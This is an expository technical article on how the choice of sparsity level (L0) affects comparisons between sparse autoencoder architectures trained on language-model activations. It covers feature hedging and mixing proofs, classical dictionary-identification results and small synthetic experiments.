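# Choosing the sparsity level when comparing sparse autoencoder architectures

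## Sparse autoencoders, L0 and the problem of a fair comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a part of speech. They have proposed many SAE designs since 2023, and each new design needs to be compared with older ones. Anyone making that comparison has to choose an L0, the average number of directions an SAE uses per token. The choice affects the scores, sometimes enough to change which design scores best.

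### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds an activation for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most SAE work takes this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Single entries of the vector rarely mean anything. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents each concept, or *feature*, as a direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

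Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, define the hypothesis by three conditions: there are many more feature directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are active in any one activation. Superposition means packing more features into a space than it has dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, calculate that if ten trillion random directions share a space of 6,000 dimensions, the average direction's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity below 0.1 with it, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. These small overlaps still cause interference between features, so it matters that few are active at once.

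If the hypothesis holds, activations have a *true L0*, which is the average number of features active in each one. Researchers know it only for synthetic data, where they choose the features themselves. For a real language model they must infer it, and the hypothesis may not hold. Costa and colleagues, for instance, cite work suggesting that some models represent days of the week in several dimensions. If a concept can span several dimensions, the number of active directions is not quite the same as the number of active concepts.

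### The network and its loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder and decoder are

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $h$ rows, one for each hidden unit, and multiplying by it gives each unit a raw score for the input. The literature calls these units *latents* to distinguish them from the model's features, which they may or may not match. The vectors $b_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the raw scores to zero, producing $a$, the list of latent activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by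 $a$, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ added back.

The number of latents $h$ is the SAE's *width* and is normally far larger than $d$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

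The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(a)$ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, though some designs omit it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, weighted by $\alpha$, is usually there to revive "dead" latents that have stopped activating. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures.

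### L0 and a worked example

L0 is the average number of active latents per token:

$$L0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert a(x) \rVert_0\big]$$

The double bars with subscript 0 count the non-zero entries of $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over tokens, so a sparser SAE has a lower L0. Suppose an SAE has 2 active latents on one token, 5 on the next and 8 on a third. Its L0 over the three tokens is (2 + 5 + 8) / 3 = 5.

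L0 counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, so a latent with an activation of 0.1 adds as much as one with an activation of 10. Because L0 is a mean over samples, it need not be a whole number, and it hides how much the count varies from sample to sample. This variation can be wide. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) plots the counts for one SAE, which has a single active latent on some samples and more than 80 on others.

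### Six architectures

The architectures in these comparisons differ mostly in how they make the code sparse. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty, and their L0 results from training with a given $\lambda$. TopK, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs have a setting $K$ that fixes or caps L0. A Matryoshka SAE can use either method.

The L1 SAE is the oldest of the six. Its activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and its penalty is the sum of the latent activations, $S(a) = \lVert a \rVert_1$. The penalty uses this sum instead of L0, the number of nonzero activations, because L0 changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. But the sum also depends on how large the activations are, so training shrinks activations that should be large, which makes reconstruction worse. Scaling the encoder down and the decoder up also lowers the penalty without changing L0 or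 the output, so researchers usually hold the decoder directions at unit length.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives every latent its own learned threshold. Its JumpReLU function sets values below the threshold to zero and passes values above it unchanged, which removes weak false positives without shrinking strong activations. The loss directly penalizes the number of active latents, $\lambda \lVert a \rVert_0$. To train the thresholds, the method estimates the gradient of the *expected* loss using the values that fall in a narrow window around each threshold.

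The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the $K$ largest latent values on each token and zeroes the rest, instead of using a sparsity penalty. With $K = 5$, each of the three tokens in the worked example would have 5 active latents, regardless of its content.

BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, applies the TopK rule to a whole batch. It keeps the $n \times K$ largest values across all $n$ tokens, so some tokens can keep more than others. With three tokens and $K = 5$, it keeps fifteen values, which could be split 2, 5 and 8. Outside training, a token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so the SAE switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, estimated from earlier batches. Its L0 is then close to $K$ but not necessarily equal to it.

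*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the reconstruction term. It orders the latents and sums the reconstruction errors of several nested groups. For example, in an SAE of width 4,096 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train for *SynthSAEBench*, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, then the first 2,048, then all of them. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. It is meant to prevent feature absorption, where, for example, a latent for female names does not fire on "Lily" because a specialised "Lily" latent fires instead. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues use BatchTopK in their language-model experiments, so $K$ sets L0. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, combines the nested loss with JumpReLU.

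The Matching Pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues replaces the encoder with a loop that starts from the activation, finds the decoder direction that best matches it, subtracts the part along that direction, and repeats on the remainder. After $K$ rounds at most $K$ latents are active, or fewer if the loop selects the same latent twice. Each selection depends on what the earlier ones have removed, whereas TopK ranks all latents at once. The reconstruction error on a given input never rises from one round to the next.

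### Why a penalty rarely lands on a chosen L0

A coefficient $\lambda$ works like a price per active latent, and a price does not settle how much anyone buys. For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive this exactly. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the threshold $\theta_i$ of latent $i$ is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

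where $\pi_i(x)$ is the latent's value before the threshold applies, $p_i$ is the probability density of that value, and $I_i$ measures how much the reconstruction error would grow if activations sitting right at the threshold dropped out. The threshold comes to rest where that growth equals $\lambda$. How many activations lie above the resting point is another matter. It depends on the scale of the activations, on the layer, on the width and on what the other latents already reconstruct.

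So a coefficient does not carry over from one model to the next. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda wanted JumpReLU SAEs with L0s of about 16, 32 and 64, to match their other SAEs. These are the penalties they used:

| Intended L0 | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Going from 64 down to 16 took a fivefold increase on one model and a twentyfold increase on the other.

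L0 can miss its target by much more on unusual data. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes L1 SAEs trained on the changes that a small fine-tuning module makes to a model's activations, with a target L0 between 20 and 50. A penalty of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, 0.1 gave 2,957, and 10 gave 7.5. After rescaling the data, the researchers got an L0 of 42.9 with a penalty of 0.08, 53.2 with 0.12, and 31.4 with 0.15, which they chose. A larger penalty normally lowers L0, so the rise from 42.9 to 53.2 may be due to chance differences between training runs, but anyone tuning by hand has to deal with such differences.

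There are several ways around this difficulty. One can train many SAEs and take the one nearest the target, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did when they picked SAEs for human raters at L0s closest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda object that this approach has led to direct comparisons between SAEs of quite different sparsity. Gao and colleagues interpolated between the L0s they had. The loss can also include the target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention a penalty proportional to $(\lVert a \rVert_0 / L0_{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, which increases as L0 moves away from the target in either direction. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts the sparsity coefficient during training by at most 0.03% per batch, raising it when L0 is too high and lowering it when L0 is too low.

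### What makes the comparison hard

Even when every SAE has exactly the L0 its trainer intended, one architecture may appear to reconstruct better simply because it was run at a higher L0. Reconstruction improves as L0 rises, because more active latents leave less of the activation unexplained. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error as a function of width and $K$ to their GPT-4 SAEs. At a width of 131,072, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for $K = 32$ and about 0.34 for $K = 128$, on a scale where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. Getting the same improvement with $K$ held at 32 would require an SAE roughly eighteen times as wide.

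Reconstruction error can therefore rank two SAEs at different L0s only when one has both the lower error and the lower L0. Otherwise, researchers usually either hold L0 equal, which is a *matched-sparsity comparison*, or sweep it and draw a *sparsity-reconstruction curve* for each architecture. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues make their main comparison at an L0 of 40. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept $\lambda$ or $K$ and plotted the damage to the language model's predictions against L0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a recent example, plots both reconstruction error and recovered language-model performance against $K$.

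Comparing architectures at equal L0 removes one source of unfairness, but researchers must still choose an L0, and which architecture does better can depend on that choice. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did at $K = 16$, but not at 32 or 64. How to interpret such a reversal depends on what one takes L0 to be, and researchers disagree about that.

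Much of the literature treats L0 as a free parameter. On this view, lower values give more sparsity and higher values give better reconstruction, any reasonably sparse setting is as legitimate as any other, and a better architecture is one with a better sparsity-reconstruction curve. Few papers defend this view explicitly; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer it from the common use of these curves. Public releases are broadly consistent with it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2 as offering SAEs with target L0s of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, from which the user chooses.

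Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that each combination of model and SAE width has a correct L0, equal to the average number of active features among those the SAE has room to represent. At a higher or lower L0, they say, individual latents mix several features instead of matching one. When L0 is too low, this happens through feature hedging, in which blending correlated features lowers the reconstruction error. If they are right, a comparison at the wrong L0 would rank architectures by how they behave when their latents mix features. Much of the evidence for this position comes from Chanin and his co-authors.

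The best L0 may also depend on the architecture and on what the SAE is for. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but it also made the effects of removing a latent more concentrated and, up to a point, made single latents better at detecting known concepts. If different uses favor different L0s in this way, it may be fairer to run a *separately tuned comparison*, with each architecture at the L0 where it scores best on the task at hand.

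## Proofs that too low an L0 rewards mixed features

The argument about L0 grew out of an earlier one about width. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with fewer latents than the data had features. Ideally, such an SAE would represent some features cleanly and ignore the others, but the latents picked up parts of the features that had no latent of their own. Chanin et al. called this feature hedging and traced it to the reconstruction term of the loss.

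### Hedging in an SAE with too few latents

The smallest case has two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE with a single latent. If the latent points along $f_1$, it reconstructs none of $f_2$ when both features are active. Tilting it slightly toward $f_2$ recovers part of $f_2$ on those inputs, but adds some $f_2$ that isn't there when only $f_1$ is active. For a small tilt of size $\varepsilon$, the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$ on inputs with both features and rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ on inputs with only $f_1$. So if the two features ever occur together, a small enough tilt lowers the total error.

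Chanin and colleagues plot this error for a *tied* SAE, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, so one direction describes the whole latent. In their example, $f_1$ is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 10%. The error is lowest when the latent points somewhere between the two features. They do not solve for the minimum, but doing so gives a latent along $f_1 + 0.30 f_2$ with an expected error of 0.070, against 0.100 for the correct latent. If the features occur together on 30% of inputs and $f_1$ occurs alone on 10%, the best latent lies along $f_1 + 0.85 f_2$ and has an expected error of 0.046, against 0.300 for the correct latent. An L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum in either case.

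They also trained ordinary single-latent SAEs, with separate encoder and decoder weights and with biases. Here $f_1$ was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often $f_2$ came with it:

| Relation | $f_2$ active, given $f_1$ | $f_2$ active, given no $f_1$ | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | never | $f_1$ plus about a quarter as much $f_2$ |
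| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

A high L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, adding $f_2$ to the latent makes it fire on inputs that contain $f_2$ alone, and the L1 term penalizes those extra activations. In a hierarchy, $f_2$ never occurs alone, and with negative correlation, the latent's negative $f_2$ component makes it fire less, so mixing creates no extra activations to penalize in either case. When the SAE had two latents, it recovered both features in the positively and negatively correlated data.

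Hedging is easy to confuse with feature absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a general one. Absorption comes from the sparsity constraint and needs a hierarchy of features. It happens when the SAE has latents for both the general and the specialised feature, and it gets worse as the SAE gets wider. It damages the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder direction intact. Hedging comes from reconstruction error, needs only a correlation between features, and distorts both the encoder and the decoder. It gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, so widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, according to Chanin and colleagues, because their inner groups of latents behave like very narrow SAEs.

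They looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. The hedging degree measures how far the old directions moved within the space of the new latents, minus the same figure for 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, it stayed above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536 and rose steeply as the width fell below about 4,096. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

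Chanin and colleagues also varied L0, from about 5 to 200. Very low values seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but they call the effect minor compared with that of width. Their 2025 measurements thus only weakly support the idea that L0 matters the way width does. However, the measure may be poorly suited to testing this, because adding latents relieves a shortage of latents but leaves the limit on L0 in place.

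### One latent allowed to fire on two features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the SAE enough latents for every feature but restrict how many can fire. When an input has more than $K$ active features, an SAE limited to $K$ active latents has to leave something out, much like an SAE that has only $K$ latents.

Their Theorem F.1 treats the smallest example. Two perpendicular features of unit length, $f_1$ and $f_2$, occur alone with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$ and together with probability $P_{12}$. A tied SAE without biases has two latents, and only the one that best matches the input fires. They fix the second latent at $f_2$ and let the first be a mixture:

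$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the dictionary is correct. When each active feature has magnitude 1 and $l_1$ fires on every input containing $f_1$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\alpha)] = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the error from adding $f_2$ when only $f_1$ is present. The second is the error when both are present, which is zero at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the latent points along $f_1 + f_2$.

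For their worked example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$ and $P_2 = 0$, which leaves 20% of inputs empty. The correct dictionary reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when it is alone and misses one whole feature when both are active, so its expected loss is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. With $\alpha = 0.6$ the error is about 0.308 on $f_1$ alone and 0.077 on the pair:

$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

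The mixture more than halves the loss.

The paper does not solve for the best mixture, but it is easy to find. A tied latent $l$ of unit length leaves an error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$ on each input where it fires, so the best $l$ has the largest average $(l \cdot x)^2$. That makes it the top principal direction of those inputs, computed without subtracting their mean. In the coordinates $f_1, f_2$, the average of $x x^\top$ is

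$$0.4\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.4\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's largest eigenvalue is about 1.047 and the average squared length of the inputs is 1.2, so the lowest loss is about 0.153. It occurs at $\alpha \approx 0.618$, very close to the 0.6 chosen earlier. The eigenvalue argument also gives a slightly stronger result than the paper's general comparison, which uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and needs $P_{12} > P_1/2$. The matrix's off-diagonal entry is $P_{12}$, so $f_1$ is not a principal direction if the features ever co-occur.

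K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm older than SAEs, takes this step explicitly. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2013) describes how the algorithm collects the inputs that use a given direction, subtracts what the other directions explain, and replaces the direction with the top singular vector of the remainder.

The example fixes the second latent at $f_2$, and this latent never fires in the mixed solution because $f_2$ never occurs alone. If the second latent can also change, a better dictionary is $l_1 = f_1$ and $l_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. This calculation is also not in the paper. On $f_1$ alone, the two latents score 1 and 0.71, so $l_1$ fires and reconstructs the input exactly. On the pair, they score 1 and 1.41, so $l_2$ fires and also reconstructs the input exactly. The loss is zero, but the dictionary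 is still mixed because it has no latent for $f_2$.

This dictionary is arguably a good description of the data. If $f_2$ appears only with $f_1$, then "$f_1$ alone" and "$f_1$ with $f_2$" cover every case where either feature is active, using one latent each time. The dictionary is wrong only relative to the directions that generated the data, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want an SAE to find. The example is also a hierarchy, with a correlation of about 0.41 between the two features, so it cannot show whether mixing requires correlation or only co-occurrence.

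### The correct dictionary is not a local minimum

A mixed dictionary with lower loss would matter less if training that started near the correct one stayed there. Theorem F.2 rules this out, for any number of features. The SAE is again tied, has no biases, and now has one latent per feature and a TopK activation function. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from the correct dictionary, pick two features $i$ and $j$, and tilt latent $i$ by a small amount toward $f_j$:

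$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the magnitudes of the two features on an input, with zero meaning inactive. The inputs fall into four groups:

| Event | What happens | Error in the plane of $f_i$ and $f_j$ | Slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Latent $i$ fires; feature $j$ is active but its latent is left out | $(m_i\varepsilon - m_j)^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | $-2m_im_j$ |
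| B | Both latents fire and feature $j$ is active | $\varepsilon^2(m_i^2+m_j^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
| C | Latent $i$ fires; feature $j$ is inactive | $\varepsilon^2m_i^2/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ | 0 |
| D | Latent $i$ does not fire | does not depend on $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

This is the trade from the single-latent case. The tilt saves error in proportion to $\varepsilon$ in event A, and costs only $\varepsilon^2$ in events B and C. Averaging over all inputs gives

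$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{P}(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

In event A both magnitudes are positive, so the slope is negative whenever event A can happen. Gradient descent then moves latent $i$ toward $f_j$, and the same holds for every other pair that meets the condition. The proof is sound within its assumptions, but it covers only the start of this movement. We cannot tell from the slope at one point where training ends or how mixed the final latents are.

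### A limit per token and an average over tokens

Theorem F.2 applies when some inputs have more than $K$ active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe this as having $K$ below the true L0, but the true L0 is an average, so the two conditions differ whenever the number of active features varies. In Theorem F.1, the incentive to mix can exist even when the expected number of active features is below 1. For example, the expected number is 0.4 when $P_1 = P_2 = P_{12} = 0.1$, although they write that it exceeds 1 whenever the two features co-occur.

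Theorem F.2 can apply even when an SAE has the true L0, a consequence that the paper does not draw. Take five independent features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that the true L0 is 2. About 32% of inputs have three or more active features. A TopK SAE with $K = 2$ has to leave something out on those inputs, so the theorem applies and the correct dictionary is not a local minimum. Raising $K$ to 5 would remove the condition, but nearly every input would then have spare active latents.

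BatchTopK mostly avoids this problem, since it can use four latents on one token and none on another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK for most of their experiments on synthetic data, and those SAEs recovered the features at the true L0. They did not test TopK separately. They expect their results to apply to it because the two designs are so similar, but their own theorem is a reason to doubt that. If it is a good guide, the L0 at which latents mix least could differ between TopK and BatchTopK on the same data, and a comparison at equal L0 would then favour one of them.

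### Which way the latents tilt

The theorem also conflicts with the experiments on the direction of mixing. Taken literally, it implies positive mixing for every pair of features that ever co-occur, but the trained SAEs show positive mixing for positively correlated features, negative mixing for anti-correlated ones, and none at zero correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write in a remark after the proof that correlation determines the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$, so that latents take on negative amounts of anti-correlated features. But they have already shown that both magnitudes are positive in event A, so this average cannot be negative. Anti-correlation makes event A rarer, which weakens the pull toward $f_j$ without reversing it.

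A likely explanation is the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the experiments include and the theorem omits. The bias is added to every reconstruction, so it can supply a constant amount of a feature that the latents miss. It did so in the single-latent experiments with independent features, where the latent did not mix features and the bias learned $f_2$ with a magnitude of 0.2, the probability that $f_2$ was active.

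The following calculation, which is in neither paper, adds a decoder bias to the theorem. Let $b_i$ and $b_j$ be its components along the two features. The slope becomes

$$-2\,\mathbb{P}(i \text{ fires}, j \text{ silent})\;\mathbb{E}\big[(m_i - b_i)(m_j - b_j) \mid i \text{ fires}, j \text{ silent}\big]$$

"Silent" means that latent $j$ does not fire, whether or not feature $j$ is active. When latent $j$ fires, it corrects for the bias, so $b_j$ affects the error only on inputs where latent $j$ is silent. The best $b_j$ is therefore the average of $m_j$ over those inputs. Latent $i$ can still pick up any tendency of feature $j$ to be stronger or weaker than this average when latent $i$ fires.

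If feature $j$ has no latent, $b_j$ is the mean of $m_j$, $b_i$ is zero, and the slope is $-2\,\text{Cov}(m_i, m_j)$. In the single-latent experiments, the slope is −0.0375 for the positively correlated features, zero for the independent features and +0.0375 for the anti-correlated features. These values agree with the direction of mixing in all three cases. Without a bias, the slopes would be −0.1, −0.1 and −0.05, and every latent would tilt toward $f_2$.

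An SAE with enough latents but too low an L0 needs an assumption about which activations it drops. Because all tokens in a batch share BatchTopK's cutoff, whether latent $j$ fires depends mainly on its own value. As an idealised version, suppose two features are each active on 40% of inputs with magnitude 1, and the SAE drops a random tenth of the activations it should have. An L0 of 1.8 against a true L0 of 2 is the same shortfall. The best bias component is 0.0625, and the slopes are:

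| Correlation | Both features active | Slope without bias | Slope with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6.4% of inputs | −0.012 | +0.025 |
| 0 | 16% | −0.029 | 0 |
| +0.4 | 25.6% | −0.046 | −0.025 |

A positive slope means training subtracts $f_j$ from latent $i$. With the bias, the slope is exactly proportional to the covariance of the two features, and its sign matches the experiments. Even a small bias is enough, because it acts on all the inputs where latent $j$ is inactive.

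The bias does not make the remark true for the TopK SAE in the theorem. With two features of nearly equal magnitude and $K = 1$, either latent is equally likely to fire when both features are active. Latent 2 then misses an active $f_2$ only when latent 1 fires instead, whatever the correlation in the data. With each feature active on 40% of inputs and the best bias, the slope is about −0.075 for independent features and still −0.025 at a correlation of −0.4. The bias weakens the positive pull but never reverses it. With many features, many other latents could fire instead, so the effect on any one pair is probably smaller.

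The decoder bias thus explains the signs in BatchTopK SAEs by making mixing depend on correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say in the same remark that features only need to co-occur for mixing to happen, which holds for the theorem but not for the SAEs they trained. Training on uncorrelated features with the decoder bias held at zero would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the latents should mix features.

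### Older results on recovering a dictionary

Schnass studied almost the same question in 2013 and found conditions under which a low limit does no harm. She analyzed the K-SVD criterion, which selects the dictionary with the best average reconstruction when each input may use at most $S$ directions. In her simplest model, each input has coefficients of fixed sizes $c_1 \ge c_2 \ge \dots$, assigned to the directions at random and with random signs. If the true directions are perpendicular, they form a local optimum whenever $c_S > c_{S+1}$, even if the smaller coefficients are not zero. For example, if each input has ten active features and $S = 3$, the true dictionary is still a local optimum as long as the third-largest coefficient is strictly larger than the fourth.

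The result differs from Theorem F.2 because of the coefficients' signs. If the signs are random, the product $m_i m_j$ averages to zero, so a tilt no longer gives a linear reduction in error and only the quadratic increase remains. Schnass also shows that the true dictionary is no longer a local optimum when two coefficients are equal and only one direction is allowed. A tilted direction then reduces the error when the signs agree, and when they disagree, the reconstruction can use the other direction without increasing the error.

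SAE researchers usually assume that features have positive magnitudes, so Schnass's random signs do not describe their data. A decoder bias partly reduces this difference. After the SAE subtracts the missing feature's average, the remainder is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and for an uncorrelated feature it averages to zero on the inputs where latent $i$ fires. Her theorem and the bias calculation both suggest that too few active latents produce mixing when the missing feature is associated on average with the latents that do fire.

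Other classical results set an upper limit on L0. Suppose two features span a plane and the SAE may use two latents on every input. With a suitable encoder, any two non-parallel directions in that plane can reconstruct every input perfectly. The correct dictionary is then one of infinitely many global minima, so reconstruction error can't be used to identify it.

Even when the dictionary is known, the code for an input may not be unique. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem of David Donoho and Michael Elad from 2003, which guarantees uniqueness below a limit that depends on the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. The reasoning is short. If one input had two different codes with at most $k$ active directions each, subtracting them would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. Directions with coherence $\mu$ allow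 such a combination only if it involves at least $1 + 1/\mu$ of them. The code is therefore unique among codes of that size if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this bound guarantees uniqueness for up to five active directions. Even the sparsest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 exceed that, with a target L0 of about 10. But the bound covers the worst case, and most codes above it may still be unique, so it doesn't give a practical ceiling for L0.

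Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, ask when the dictionary itself can be found by minimising the L1 norm of the codes while reproducing every input exactly. In their model each coefficient is nonzero with probability $p$ and then follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Given enough samples, the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if

$$\mu_2 < 1 - p$$

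$\mu_2$ is the square root of the sum of one direction's squared cosine similarities with all the others, taken for the direction where this value is largest. The more features are active at once, the closer to perpendicular their directions have to be. In a three-dimensional illustration with perpendicular directions, 20 samples at $p = 0.5$ met the condition for a local minimum, while 100 samples at $p = 0.9$ did not.

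This limit applies to the data, so if a language model's activations contained too many features at once, the guarantee would fail even for an SAE with exactly the true L0. The guarantee also assumes as many directions as dimensions, whereas SAEs normally have many more latents than dimensions. Gribonval and Schnass left that case open.

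## Small synthetic experiments with L0 too low, correct and too high

The proofs cover the first small step away from a correct dictionary, but not where training ends. To find where it ends, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features. They gave the features perpendicular directions, chose how often each would be active and which would tend to occur together, and summed the active features to make each input. Most of the SAEs used BatchTopK, had one latent per feature and trained on 15 million inputs. After training, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each latent's decoder direction with each feature.

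### Five features

The smallest design has five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly.

BatchTopK allows a fractional average L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained another SAE at an L0 of 1.8, starting from the correct dictionary. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive amount of feature 0 and nothing of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of feature 0 instead. Since training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, unlucky random starting weights can't explain the poor solution.

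They then kept L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. The amount of feature 0 in the other latents rose with the correlation, from negative to positive, and was zero when there was no correlation. In another sweep, they held the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and varied L0 from 1.7 to 2.0. Mixing got worse the further L0 fell below 2. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features so little that they were hard to analyze systematically. When the features overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition, even an L0 of 1.8 damaged the latents too much, but an SAE trained at 1.9 showed the same pattern of signs with more noise.

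Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry most about the negative correlations, since most concepts in language are unrelated. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". The five-feature data probably exaggerate this danger. Two features that are each active on 40% of inputs can have a correlation of −0.4, but two that are each active on one input in a thousand and never occur together have a correlation of only about −0.001. If mixing shrinks with the correlation, as it did in the sweep, any one such pair would have a tiny effect. Thousands of these effects could still add up, but an experiment with five features cannot show whether they do.

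### Fifty features and twenty features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a larger experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a random mixture of positive and negative correlations. Feature 0 is the most frequent and feature 49 the rarest, and the true L0 is 11. They trained SAEs at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

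A forum post from the same group, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a version with 20 features, all positively correlated with feature 0, and a true L0 of about 5. The SAEs had L0s of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8:

| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 3 | Feature 0 mixed even more strongly into the other latents; latents for features 1–10 completely broken |
| 4 | Feature 0 mixed into all the other latents instead of having its own; latents for features 1–5 the most damaged |
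| 5 | All features correct |
| 6 | Some latents slightly wrong, with no systematic pattern |
| 8 | Most latents completely broken, again with no systematic pattern |

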